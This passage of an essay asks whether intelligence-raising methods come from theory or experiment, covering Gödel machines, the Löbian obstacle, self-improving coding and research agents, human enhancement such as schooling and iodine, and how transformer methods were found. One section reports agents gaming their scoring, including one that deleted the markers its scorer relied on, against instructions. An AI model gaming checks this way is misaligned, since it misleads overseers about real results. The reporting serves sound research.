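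Schmidhuber's machine can also use test results, by proving that a change has a higher expected reward given those results. But the proof would need axioms that connect success on past tasks with success on future ones, and those axioms are missing.

### The Löbian obstacle

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) describes another problem, which would remain even with perfect axioms about the world and unlimited time. It arises when a machine that takes an action only after proving it safe tries to build a more intelligent successor that uses the same axioms and follows the same rule. The machine can't check all of the successor's future actions in advance, because the point of building a successor is for it to work out things its builder hasn't. So the machine needs a general assurance that any action the successor proves safe really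 is safe.

In logical terms, the machine must prove many statements of the form "if these axioms prove P, then P is true". In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that a system that includes arithmetic can prove such a statement only when it can already prove P itself. His theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency:

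1. Suppose the axioms prove "if P is provable, then P is true".
2. Add the assumption that P is false. The enlarged system can now prove that P is not provable from the original axioms.
3. If P is not provable from the original axioms, then adding "P is false" to them creates no contradiction. So the enlarged system has proved its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's theorem, the enlarged system must therefore be inconsistent. Since adding "P is false" leads to a contradiction, the original axioms already prove P.

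The machine can therefore guarantee the successor's judgment that an action is safe only if the machine can already prove from its own axioms that the action is safe. It can't approve the successor's reasoning as a whole.

The Gödel machine seems to face the same difficulty. Schmidhuber suggests it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher is worthwhile. But faster searching helps only if it leads to good rewrites, and if the axioms contained a hidden contradiction, the machine would make bad rewrites sooner. Schmidhuber can assume the axioms are consistent when he proves his theorem about the machine, but the machine can't prove this from the axioms themselves.

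The simplest remedy is to give each successor a weaker set of axioms. A machine can have an extra axiom that its successor's weaker system is reliable, and the successor can have one about a still weaker system. But with 100 such levels, the chain ends after 100 generations. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid the obstacle, though they thought these only partly solved the underlying puzzle. They left open the case of probabilistic reasoning.

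Other researchers dropped the requirement of certainty. *Logical Induction*, published in 2016 by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, describes a procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical claims and revises them as it computes for longer. They proved that it learns to treat its own later probabilities as reliable. The procedure is computable but far too slow to use, and the proof falls short of showing that a machine could approve a redesigned successor. Schmidhuber had also suggested that a realistic machine should work with probable statements, since all physical hardware makes errors, and he expected this to avoid some problems of consistency.

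The obstacle has had little effect on practical AI development, because it only affects a machine that requires proof. A machine could instead judge a successor by its record, as an employer does when hiring someone without proof that the person reasons soundly.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues took this route with the Darwin Gödel Machine, a population of coding agents that rewrite their own code and keep a record of what worked. Each agent consists of a language model and a surrounding program, often called a scaffold or harness, which gives the model its tools and instructions and controls its input. The agents rewrite only the surrounding program, so the language model never changes.

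The process begins with a single basic agent that can run commands and can view or overwrite whole files. One round goes like this:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A separate language model reads a log of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent edits its own code to make that improvement, which produces a child.
4. The system tests the child on ten programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it goes on to 50 more, and the most promising agents get another 140.
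5. Every child that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

The chance that the system picks an agent as a parent is proportional to a weight:

weight = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1 ÷ (1 + number of working children)

An agent that solves 50 per cent of its tasks and has no children gets a weight of 0.5, against about 0.05 for a childless agent that solves 20 per cent. Once the better agent has three working children, its weight falls to 0.125. So the system picks strong agents more often but still picks weak ones occasionally, which is useful because an unimpressive change sometimes makes a later one possible. The line that led to the best agent included two versions that scored worse than their parents.

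Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds on each of two sets of programming tasks: SWE-bench, whose tasks are problems in real Python projects, and Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. They also ran versions with parts of the system removed:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20% | 14% |
| Full system | 50% | 38% |
| Starting agent makes every change | 39% | 28% |
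| Always changes the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30% |
| Always changes the latest agent, no archive | 23% | 14% |

The third row is the most informative about self-improvement. In that version, the starting agent made all the changes, so the agents it produced never helped to improve later ones. This version still achieved 19 of the 30 points gained on SWE-bench. Most of the gain therefore came from ordinary search by a fixed improver, and perhaps 11 points came from self-improvement.

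The Polyglot scores also show why it is risky to select agents by their test scores. The score rose by 24 points on the 50 tasks that the system used to choose agents. On the full set, it rose by 16.5 points, from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent, which is still a large gain. The best scorer on a small test has usually had some luck, so its score there tends to overstate its ability.

The agents' inventions are sensible and rather familiar. They learned to view part of a file, to replace a passage without rewriting the rest, and to make several attempts at a task and choose the best. Some of these improvements carried over to other models. The agent developed with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench did even better with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scoring 59.5 per cent against 19 per cent for the starting agent. The agent developed on Polyglot scored only about one point higher than the starting agent with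 either of those models. Zhang and colleagues take both results as evidence that the improvements generalise, but the Polyglot result barely supports this.

One SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost an estimated $22,000. Only about half of the new agents could still edit code, but the first ten tasks were enough to filter out the broken ones, so most of the money went to testing agents that worked.

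The agents could not change the tasks, the scoring, the rule for picking parents or the model that proposed improvements, all of which people had chosen. Zhang and colleagues write that a future version could retrain its own language model, but they left this out because of the computing power it would require. The experiment therefore shows that agents can improve the software around a model, but leaves open whether they can improve the methods that make models intelligent.

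Later systems relax some of these restrictions. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes *Hyperagents*, which lets agents edit the procedure that proposes changes. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) covers the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which favours agents whose descendants have done well, regardless of the agents' own scores. This criterion is a little closer to Schmidhuber's target theorem, in which the value of a rewrite depends partly on the later rewrites it makes possible.

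### Research agents that improve research agents

Good programming is only part of AI research. In September 2026, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues reported a similar experiment on agents that do research tasks (*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*). Their system, AIDE², has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent receives code and a measure of how well it works, and edits the code to raise its score. The tasks include training models, designing algorithms for hard puzzles and improving other agents. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's own code.

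Each research agent gets the same budget per task for its language model and experiments, so a rewrite can't score higher by spending more. The agent gets one set of scores while it works, but the outer loop grades it on separate, hidden data. If the grade beats the best so far, the new version replaces the old one.

Over eight days, the outer loop tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Staff at Weco AI, the company behind the study, developed their own research agent over two years, and it scored 0.749 on the same tasks.

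The number of accepted rewrites is weaker evidence than it looks. Even if 100 agents were equally good and their grades differed only by luck, the best grade so far would be beaten about four times on average. Srikanth and colleagues ran the experiment twice more, with two rewrites accepted in one run and four in the other.

The researchers have better evidence from four sets of tasks that they did not use for selection. The final agent beat the starting agent on all four and matched or beat the company's own agent. One task was to improve a physics-based weather forecasting model, a subject absent from the selection tasks. The two improved agents they tested both found the same kind of change to the model's calculations in all three attempts. The starting agent and the company's agent each found a comparable change at most once.

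Some of the improvement came from shortening the agent's requests to the language model. The starting agent included the full history of its attempts in most requests. The final agent used short summaries instead, which made a typical request about 50 times shorter on two of the four sets of tasks and left more money for trying ideas. It also divided its effort among several strategies, whereas the starting agent had always worked on the best solution so far.

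These are useful gains in research efficiency, but the main run was "recursive" only in a loose sense. The company's human-built agent made all 99 rewrites of the research agents, and none of the improved agents took over the editing. The Darwin Gödel Machine is more recursive in this respect, since its agents edit themselves. The comparison with two years of human work also needs care, because the agent that made the rewrites was the product of those two years.

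An intelligence explosion would need agents that are better at research to also be better at improving research agents. Srikanth and colleagues tested this in what they call an ignition test. They put an improved agent in charge of the outer loop for three runs of 50 steps, and compared these with three runs led by the company's agent. The average final grade was 0.780 with the improved agent and 0.782 with the company's. The researchers call the result inconclusive, because three runs each were too few to detect a modest difference and more would have been prohibitively expensive.

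### What changes when a test replaces a proof

A change can raise a test score without being an improvement. Zhang and colleagues saw this when they asked their system to fix a fault in which the language model claimed to have used a tool that it had never run. Their scoring program used special markers in the log to detect the fault. One agent deleted the code that wrote the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone, and got a perfect score without fixing the fault. It did this even though the scoring code was hidden from the agents, and this kind of cheating was more common when they could see the code.

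Selection on a score doesn't always make cheating worse. Srikanth and colleagues measured cheating on 38 cases in which an agent had to speed up a small piece of a program, counting a case as cheating when the apparent gain failed to carry over to the full program. The rate fell from 55 per cent for the starting agent to 32 per cent for the final one, compared with 39 per cent for the company's agent. The fall is encouraging, but the final agent cheated in only three fewer cases than the company's agent.

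A proof wouldn't necessarily have prevented the trick with the markers. A Gödel machine proves that a rewrite increases reward as defined by its axioms. If the axioms defined success as a clean log, deleting the markers would be a provable improvement. Proof protects against luck and faulty reasoning but, like a test, it doesn't protect against a badly stated goal.

Testing also gives people less understanding of what they have built than a proof would. A proof that a change helps contains a reason, even if it is hard to read. Srikanth and colleagues can't tell which parts of their final agent matter. They found that one part, a rule meant to avoid picking solutions that had scored well by luck, had never changed a choice. Another part repaired a scoring script that gave no credit at all if a single test case failed. The repair was legitimate, but it may have raised the agent's grade without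 making it a better researcher.

Tests vary in reliability. Chen and colleagues rank the signals that guide self-improvement from formal verifiers, the most reliable, down to a model's evaluation of its own work. They find that the strongest demonstrations of self-improvement rely on the more reliable signals. Programming is a favourable case because running the code shows fairly clearly whether it works, but there is no comparable check on whether a research question is worth asking.

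In return, testing allows self-improvement without a complete theory of the machine and its surroundings. Nobody had to write axioms about weather models or prove that an agent's successors would reason soundly. But the tests cost money. In AIDE², grading a rewrite cost far more than proposing one, so the researchers used an expensive language model to propose rewrites and a cheap one to run the agents they were grading.

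## What does the record of raising human intelligence show?

People were trying to improve human minds long before computers existed, so the human record offers a separate test of whether methods for raising intelligence come from theory. Human intelligence itself arose without theory, through random genetic changes. Most of these were useless or harmful, but people with the useful ones tended to leave more descendants.

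So trial and error can produce intelligence without any theory, given enough time. According to Bostrom and Sandberg's *The Wisdom of Nature* (2008), a mutation that improves its carriers' reproductive success by 0.1 per cent takes about 9,200 generations, or 230,000 years, to spread from 0.01 per cent of a population to half of it. With a 10 per cent advantage, it still takes about 2,300 years.

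### Why haven't people already evolved to be cleverer?

Natural selection has acted on the brain for a very long time, which is a reason to be suspicious of easy improvements. Bostrom and Sandberg propose a test for any drug, gene or other treatment that is supposed to make people smarter. They ask why, if the change is beneficial, people have not already evolved that way, and they accept three kinds of answer.

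Some of the trade-offs that limited human brain growth have changed. The brain makes up 2 per cent of the body's mass but uses about 20 per cent of its energy, or about 60 per cent in newborns. When food was scarce, a brain that needed more energy was a serious risk, and a baby with a larger head might not fit through the birth canal. Many people now have plenty of food and access to caesarean sections. A treatment that made the brain grow for longer in infancy might therefore have harmed hunter-gatherers but be useful today.

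Another answer is value discordance, which means that people want things other than as many descendants as possible, as their use of contraception shows. Greater mathematical ability might be worth having even if it led to fewer children. But anyone who gives this answer has to explain how the treatment would reduce reproduction, and then judge that drawback acceptable. If nobody can think of a drawback, Bostrom and Sandberg suspect that the treatment has an important effect that nobody has noticed.

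The last is an evolutionary restriction, a limit on what natural selection can produce. Cells can't make silicon chips, however useful a chip in the brain might be. Selection can also get stuck when a large change would help but every small step towards it does harm. People might be better off without an appendix, but a slightly smaller appendix is more likely to become inflamed. Some useful changes haven't had time to spread. The ability to digest milk in adulthood has been spreading for only 5,000 to 10,000 years, and people who lack it can take a pill instead.

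This heuristic narrows the search for a method but doesn't supply one. It makes longer brain growth a promising candidate, but it doesn't identify a drug that would prolong growth or predict how much more intelligent the child would be. Bostrom and Sandberg call which treatments work "an empirical question" and intend their heuristic to complement clinical trials. They also admit that people may find several plausible evolutionary explanations that conflict. If one favours a treatment and another counts against it, more evidence is needed.

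### The Algernon argument

Yudkowsky's *Algernon's Law* (1996) had already made the argument more bluntly: "Any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage." The law is named after the mouse in Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*, in which an operation makes the mouse, and then a man, much more intelligent for a while.

He reasons that if a simple mutation made people far more intelligent without any drawback, its carriers would have had more children, and most people would have it by now. So any simple change that greatly raises intelligence probably has a drawback.

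Yudkowsky allowed plenty of exceptions to Algernon's law. People could combine many changes that are harmful alone but helpful together, which natural selection would take a very long time to do. They could also accept a trade-off, such as strengthening one ability at the expense of others. The mailing-list post *Nootropics and Algernon's Law* (Yudkowsky, 1997) quotes Michael Bowling, who pointed out that the law doesn't limit the size of an enhancement and implies only that the enhanced person's genes will be less likely to spread.

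Drugs may be a further exception, because natural selection can act only on substances that bodies make. Penicillin, for example, works even though humans never evolved to produce it.

The argument is a reasonable warning against expecting a miracle pill, but it doesn't help researchers find a treatment that works. Yudkowsky considered how to strengthen a particular mental ability and doubted that anyone knew enough to predict which other abilities would suffer. He thought researchers would have to find out by trying it.

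### Schooling

The best-tested way to raise intelligence scores is to send people to school, though schools weren't invented for this purpose. According to *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span*, their main purpose is to teach particular knowledge and skills, but the mental effort involved may also improve memory and reasoning.

Researchers usually measure the effect of education on intelligence in IQ points. IQ tests score people relative to the population, on a scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so about two thirds of people score between 85 and 115. The main difficulty is that more intelligent people tend to stay in education longer, so simply comparing people with more and less education would exaggerate the benefit.

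Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018) combined studies that try to get round this problem. Their meta-analysis, *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?*, covers 142 estimates from 42 data sets with over 600,000 participants. Eriksson, Sorjonen and colleagues (2024), in *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect*, list its results for three kinds of study:

| Comparison | IQ points per extra year |
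|---|---|
| Children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school | 5.23 |
| People educated before and after a rise in the school-leaving age | 2.06 |
| People with more and less higher education, adjusted for an earlier test score | 1.20 |

The evidence from cut-off dates and school-leaving ages is fairly strong, because children don't choose when they are born or how long the law requires them to stay in school. Norway, for example, raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine between 1955 and 1972, at different times in different areas. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* cites an estimate that this reform raised scores by 3.7 IQ points per extra year of schooling, based on military tests of more than 100,000 men.

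The figure for higher education is much less certain. Suppose two children both score 110 at age ten, and only one later goes to university. The childhood score is an imperfect measure, so the one who went was probably a little more intelligent at 18 than the score suggests. Adjusting for childhood scores therefore removes only part of the existing difference between people who go to university and people who don't, and the rest looks like a benefit of university. Eriksson and colleagues corrected for this in one British data set, and also for the crudeness of the adult test, which had only 23 possible scores. They estimated a gain of 0.4 points per year, or just over one point for a three-year degree.

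These figures also can't simply be added up across years of school. Twelve years at 5.23 points each would come to about 63 points, which is not believable. The largest estimate comes from the start of school, and the effects appear to shrink at later stages.

Millions of people have gone to school over generations, but nobody knows quite why schooling raises intelligence test scores. Medical Xpress (2018) reports that Ritchie and Tucker-Drob left open whether an extra year of school changes the brain or just makes pupils better at taking tests.

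Test scores have also risen without anyone aiming to raise them. *Pervasiveness of the IQ Rise* reports that scores on one vocabulary test rose by an average of 2.29 points per decade between 1971 and 2007, about 8 points in total. That is more than most deliberate methods achieve, although higher vocabulary scores may reflect wider knowledge more than better reasoning.

### Iodine

Iodine supplementation comes closer to having a theory behind it. The body needs iodine to make thyroid hormones, which help to control how brain cells move into place, specialise and acquire their insulation. A severe shortage before or soon after birth can cause lasting brain damage.

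Much of this explanation came after the treatment. Doctors were giving iodine to people with goitre, a swelling of the thyroid gland, in the 1820s, about a century before anyone isolated a thyroid hormone. But the biology has since helped doctors decide who needs iodine and when. If the hormones guide brain growth before birth, pregnant women are an obvious group to treat.

Bougma, Aboud and colleagues (2013), in *Iodine and Mental Development of Children 5 Years Old and Under*, reviewed 24 studies. Bougma, Aboud and colleagues (2014), in *Correction*, fixed an error in the review's figures and put the best estimate of iodine's benefit at half a standard deviation, or 7.5 IQ points. Only two of the studies were randomised trials in which some mothers received a placebo. In the Congolese trial, the children of treated mothers scored 115 on average, against 103 for the others, but the trial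 had only 75 children.

The evidence on timing is less consistent than the biology might suggest. In one Ecuadorian study, children whose mothers had received iodine before conception scored 11 points higher than untreated children, while treatment from the fourth to the seventh month of pregnancy made little difference. But in the Congolese trial, mothers received iodine in the second or third trimester, and their children still benefited.

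Treating iodine deficiency in older children has given mixed results. *Diet and the Developing Brain* covers four studies of deficient adolescents. Three found gains in non-verbal IQ, but there were few gains in other abilities, and some of the studies had serious flaws. The benefit is also harder to establish when the deficiency is milder. *Iodine status and supplementation in pregnancy* describes the trials in mildly to moderately deficient pregnant women as inconclusive.

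Iodine raises intelligence by repairing a deficiency, so there is no reason to expect a child who already gets enough iodine to gain another 7.5 points from taking more. The Algernon argument doesn't apply to this kind of repair, because no mutation can make a body produce a chemical element that its food lacks.

### Brain training and stimulants

Brain training is an unusual case in which a plausible theory came first, but only testing could show that the method didn't work. People who can hold more information in mind also tend to reason better, so exercises that improve memory might be expected to improve reasoning. In 2010 the neuroscientist Adrian Owen and colleagues reported on 11,430 people who had practised mental exercises on a computer for six weeks. The participants got better at every exercise, but the gains did not carry over to untrained tests, even ones that required similar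 skills. Later trials have sometimes found gains on very similar tasks, but the evidence that brain training raises general intelligence is poor.

Researchers discovered the mental effects of stimulants partly by accident. In 1937 the American psychiatrist Charles Bradley reported that children who took Benzedrine, an amphetamine, did much better at their schoolwork. By the usual account, he had been trying to treat their headaches. The chemists who developed the drug were not working from a theory of intelligence.

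In 2020, Carl Roberts and colleagues combined the results of drug trials in healthy adults and found small average gains from methylphenidate (sold as Ritalin) and modafinil, but none from amphetamine. These gains were on particular tests shortly after a dose, so they don't show a lasting rise in intelligence.

The evolutionary heuristic gives a reason for caution. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) explains that a drug that keeps people awake may have harmful effects that are hard to predict, because sleep has functions besides saving energy that scientists don't understand well. If people slept only to save energy, the drug would be fairly harmless now that food is plentiful.

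### Predicting intelligence from genes

Genetic prediction relies even less on understanding how intelligence works. Researchers collect DNA and test scores from a large number of people. At each of many places where DNA commonly varies, they compare people who carry no copies, one copy or two copies of a particular variant. If the average scores are 100.0, 100.3 and 100.6, the variant gets a weight of 0.3 points per copy. To predict a new person's score, they add up the results:

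predicted difference from average = (weight₁ × copies₁) + (weight₂ × copies₂) + …

Suppose there are only two variants, with weights of 0.3 and −0.2. Someone with two copies of the first and one of the second has a predicted score 0.4 points higher than someone with no copies of either. Real predictions use thousands of variants or more, and most have tiny effects, as the Algernon argument would suggest. These predictions can be made without knowing what any of the variants does in the brain.

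The resulting formula is an empirical law. It can predict fairly well for people who resemble those in the original study, but it tends to do worse for people of different ancestry. It is also a poor guide to editing genes, because changing a highly weighted variant in an embryo might do nothing. The variant may have a high weight only because people often inherit it along with another variant that has the real effect, or because parents who carry it raise their children differently.

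Researchers can use the same kind of data to study schooling. Children get a random selection of their parents' genetic variants, including some associated with staying longer in education. If people with more of these variants also score higher on intelligence tests, schooling may be the reason. *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer's disease* used this approach and estimated a gain of 0.16 standard deviations, or about 2.4 IQ points, per year of schooling. But some of the variants might affect intelligence directly, which is hard to rule out without knowing what they do.

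### Human brains and AI systems as objects of experiment

None of these methods came from a theory that predicted how much the method would help. This fits the view that people have to discover such methods by experiment, but it is weak evidence about machines, because human brains are very hard to experiment on.

A developer can read every number in a neural network, make an exact copy, change one thing and run both versions on the same test, which nobody can do with a person. Even identical twins have had different lives, and it would be unethical to keep one of them out of school to measure the effect of schooling. Eriksson and colleagues needed elaborate statistics to separate the effect of university from the abilities students already had. A developer can avoid this problem by training two copies of the same network in different ways.

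Experiments on software can also be much faster. People in the British data set took one test at age ten and the other at 34, while AIDE² completed its 99 rewrites in eight days. Training a large model from scratch costs far more and takes longer, though still much less time than a child takes to grow up.

A successful change is also easier to spread in AI than in people. Teachers have to educate each new generation from the beginning, whereas a developer who finds a better set of weights can copy it to thousands of machines. If the improved system is good at AI research, it can help with the next experiment almost immediately.

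Progress in raising human intelligence may have been slow more because experiments are slow and restricted than because of any deep obstacle to theory. Researchers building a theory of neural networks also have far better data than those who study the brain.

The Algernon argument is also much weaker for machines. Natural selection had millions of years to find the simple improvements to the brain, while people have been designing neural networks for less than a century, so simple changes with large benefits could easily remain. A developer who thinks of one should still ask why nobody has adopted it, but it is far more believable that a change is untried in an AI system than in the human brain.

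## How were the methods behind today's AI found?

Researchers who invent an AI method usually publish their reasons for trying it, often with the results of variants that did worse, so readers can check how much theory supported the method when it was new. Most of the core methods in today's language models had some theoretical support, but rarely enough to predict how well they would work.

### The transformer

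Nearly all large language models are transformers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the design as a better way to translate between languages.

The best translation systems of the time mostly used recurrent networks, typically a kind called the LSTM (long short-term memory). A recurrent network reads a sentence one word at a time, updating a running summary as it goes. It can't start on a word until it has finished the previous one, so it can't make full use of a chip that can do thousands of calculations at once. Researchers had already added a component called attention, which gives the network direct access to every word of the original sentence. Vaswani and colleagues built a network that used attention without recurrence.

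For each word, attention works like this:

1. The network multiplies the numbers that represent the word by three tables of learned parameters. This produces three lists of numbers, known as a query, a key and a value.
2. It scores every word in the text by multiplying the query by that word's key, entry by entry, and adding up the products.
3. It divides the scores by the square root of the length of the lists, then converts them into weights that add up to 1. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 67, 24 and 9 per cent.
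4. It averages the words' values using these weights.

Theory helped with two parts of the design. Counting operations was enough to show that a transformer could process all the words of a training text at once. A short calculation also explains the division in step 3. If each list has 64 entries that vary randomly around zero with a standard deviation of 1, a typical score is about 8 above or below zero. Scores that far apart would give one word nearly all the weight, and the slopes that guide training would almost vanish. Dividing the scores by 8, the square root of 64, reduces their typical size to 1.

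Vaswani and colleagues had no calculation that predicted how well the transformer would translate. It runs several attention calculations side by side, and they had to find the right number by trial. Using only one lowered the score on the standard measure of translation quality by 0.9 points, and using too many also lowered it. The transformer is therefore a case where theory narrowed the search.

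### Gated units

Between its attention steps, a transformer has layers of simpler units. An ordinary unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive and 0 otherwise. A gated unit computes two totals, turns one into a number called a gate, and multiplies the other by it. If the other total is 3, a gate of 0.9 gives an output of 2.7 and a gate of 0.1 gives 0.3.

Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, compared five kinds of gated unit with three ordinary ones. Gated layers need three tables of parameters where ordinary layers need two, so he made them a third narrower to keep the comparison fair. These were the losses on new text after full training:

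| Unit | Gated? | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU (the standard unit) | No | 1.677 |
| GELU | No | 1.679 |
| Swish | No | 1.683 |
| GLU (the original gated unit) | Yes | 1.663 |
| Bilinear (multiplies the two totals directly) | Yes | 1.648 |
| ReGLU | Yes | 1.645 |
| SwiGLU | Yes | 1.636 |
| GEGLU | Yes | 1.633 |

Every gated unit beat every ordinary one, though the top two are too close to rank. The bilinear unit beat the original gated unit even though it has no real gate, since nothing limits its multiplier to a range between closed and open. A gate opening and closing therefore can't be the whole explanation for the units' success. Shazeer offered no other explanation and attributed their success to "divine benevolence".

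Gated units later became standard in large language models, though the gain is modest. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured a compute-equivalent gain of 1.17 for SwiGLU over GELU in a small transformer. Researchers found the units' benefit by empirical search, and six years later *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still describes the theoretical reasons for it as poorly understood. The paper looks for those reasons in how evenly a network learns.

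### Batch normalization

Batch normalization had a much fuller theory behind it, but the theory was probably wrong.

In *Batch Normalization*, Ioffe and Szegedy (2015) started from a problem in networks with many layers. Each layer takes the previous layer's output as its input, so when training changes the early layers, the later ones have to keep adapting to new inputs. They called this "internal covariate shift" and reasoned that steadier inputs would speed up training. Researchers already knew that networks learn faster when the data going into the first layer has an average of zero and a standard spread.

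Their method does something similar inside the network. For each unit, it takes the values from a small batch of training examples, subtracts their average and divides by their standard deviation. Values of 2, 4 and 6 become about −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Two learned parameters can then stretch and shift the results. With this change, a leading image classifier reached the same accuracy in a fourteenth of the training steps.

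Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues tested this explanation three years later in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018). They added constantly changing random noise after each normalization step, which made the later layers' inputs even less steady than in a network without normalization. If batch normalization worked by keeping those inputs steady, the noise should have removed its benefit. The noisy network still trained almost as well as one with ordinary batch normalization, and much better than one with none.

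Santurkar and colleagues proposed that batch normalization makes the loss change more smoothly as the parameters change. The slope at one point then better predicts the slope nearby, so training can safely take larger steps. They supported this with measurements and a proof that holds under certain conditions.

Later work offered more explanations and also raised doubts that normalization is necessary. Transformers use a related method called layer normalization. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*, plotted what these layers did in trained networks and saw S-shaped curves. They replaced each normalization layer with an S-shaped function, tanh(αx), where α is learned. In language models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, the final loss stayed within 0.01 of the original. *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025) reports a search through similar functions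 that found one better than both layer normalization and tanh(αx). *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks* (2025) offers a new theory that normalization limits how sharply a network's output can change.

Ioffe and Szegedy's reasoning seems to have misidentified the cause, but it narrowed the search by directing them to the right part of the network. They then found by experiment that their method worked.

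### The alchemy dispute

Ali Rahimi, then at Google, used batch normalization as one of his examples when he attacked this way of working in December 2017. He was accepting an award at a major conference for an old paper he had written with Benjamin Recht, and he told the audience that "machine learning has become alchemy" (Synced, 2017). In *An Addendum to Alchemy*, Recht (2017) explained that they did not mean the word as an insult, since alchemy was a methodology that produced practical results.

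Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, took it as an insult anyway. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he replied that inventions have almost always come before the theory that explains them, as the telescope came before optics. Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) takes its title from LeCun's comparison of a researcher who uses only well-understood methods to someone who searches for lost keys where the light is good instead of where they dropped them.

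LeCun's history is a bit selective. Radio did come before information theory, as he says, but James Clerk Maxwell's equations predicted radio waves about twenty years before anyone produced them, so some technologies do begin with a theory. LeCun's stronger point is that if researchers had refused to use methods until somebody could explain them, the field would have gone without many of its best methods, including batch normalization.

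In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi wrote that "Math for math's sake won't help" and that he wanted simple experiments and simple theorems, so that newcomers could understand why methods work. The noise experiment that Santurkar and colleagues published five months later is a good example. It needed no advanced mathematics, and it overturned an explanation that most of the field had accepted.

### Reasoning trained by reinforcement learning

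The most important method of the last two years has been reinforcement learning, in which a system gets rewards for good results. Developers use it to train language models to reason through a problem in writing before answering.

The idea came together in stages. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google found that large models solved more maths problems when the prompt included examples with the working written out. One model's score on a set of school problems rose from 18 to 57 per cent, while small models gained little or nothing. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which had learned to produce long chains of reasoning through reinforcement learning, but did not publish the recipe. The Chinese company DeepSeek published one in January 2025. It works roughly like this:

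1. The model writes several answers to the same problem, say 16.
2. A program checks each final answer and gives 1 for a correct one and 0 for a wrong one.
3. The trainer subtracts the average reward. If four of the 16 answers are correct, the average is 0.25, so each correct answer gets 0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25.
4. Training makes the words in the above-average answers more likely and the words in the others less likely.

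DeepSeek gave its model no human examples of good reasoning at this stage of training, but the model's score on a difficult American maths competition rose from 16 to 71 per cent.

The basic updating rule does come from theory. In 1992 Ronald Williams proved that such updates raise the expected reward on average. But the proof doesn't show how much a language model will improve, or whether it will learn to reason. DeepSeek's researchers also tried grading each step of the reasoning and searching through a tree of possible continuations, as the best Go programs do. Both ideas were at least as plausible in advance as the method that worked, but neither worked well for them.

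The recipe also fails on a weak model. If all 16 answers are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing. A model that solves a problem 20 per cent of the time will get at least one correct answer out of 16 in 97 per cent of cases, but one that solves it one time in 10,000 will do so in fewer than one case in 600. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning began to work partly because the underlying models had become good enough to earn some reward. Someone who tried the same recipe on a much weaker model could easily have dismissed it.

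### Retesting the published improvements

All four methods succeeded, which makes the reasoning behind them look better than it was. Researchers have had equally plausible reasons for many changes that did not help.

In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) retested dozens of published changes to the transformer on one model design with 223 million parameters, using the same code, data and hyperparameters. Most of the changes did not meaningfully improve performance. Most of those that helped were small, such as gated units and a simpler form of normalization, or made the model larger or slower. Several of the other helpful changes came from people who had worked in the same code base that Narang and colleagues used, which suggests that some published gains depend on details of the code rather than on the idea.

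The retests may have been unfair, since a new design may need its own learning rate. Narang and colleagues kept the settings fixed because they wanted changes that help without special tuning. They conceded that this may be too strict. They also asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the new versions. Six replied, and all confirmed that the versions were correct.

Results were similar five years later. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, tested 19 newer changes on models with 1.2 billion parameters (their count of 20 includes the unmodified model). Six scored worse than the unmodified model, seven made no clear difference and six scored better. After a correction for the number of comparisons, only two of the improvements remained statistically significant. One of those two failed to train in all three attempts at 3 billion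 parameters.

The survivor, a change to attention called Softpick, raised the average score on 12 tests from 48.3 to 49.2 per cent. Even this evidence is thin. Zhao and colleagues could only roughly estimate the effect of luck, because they relied mainly on three runs of the unmodified model. By a statistical test that allows for so few runs, luck would produce a gap this large about once in 190 times. With 19 changes to compare, a strict standard would require that luck produce it no more than about once in 380.

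They also found that loss can be a poor guide to a change's value. One change to attention raised the loss by only 2.4 per cent but cut the average test score by 16 percentage points.

### The bitter lesson

Rich Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, described a recurring pattern in AI research in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers built their own knowledge of the subject into their programs, which helped at first. Then computers got faster, and general methods that could use the extra computing power overtook the hand-built ones. Sutton named two such methods, search and learning.

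Sutton was criticising programs that contain people's ideas about chess strategy or the structure of speech, though his argument is sometimes read as a case against theory. A method derived from a mathematical theory of learning could be the kind of general method he recommends. The reinforcement learning rule above, for example, is both general and partly derived from theory.

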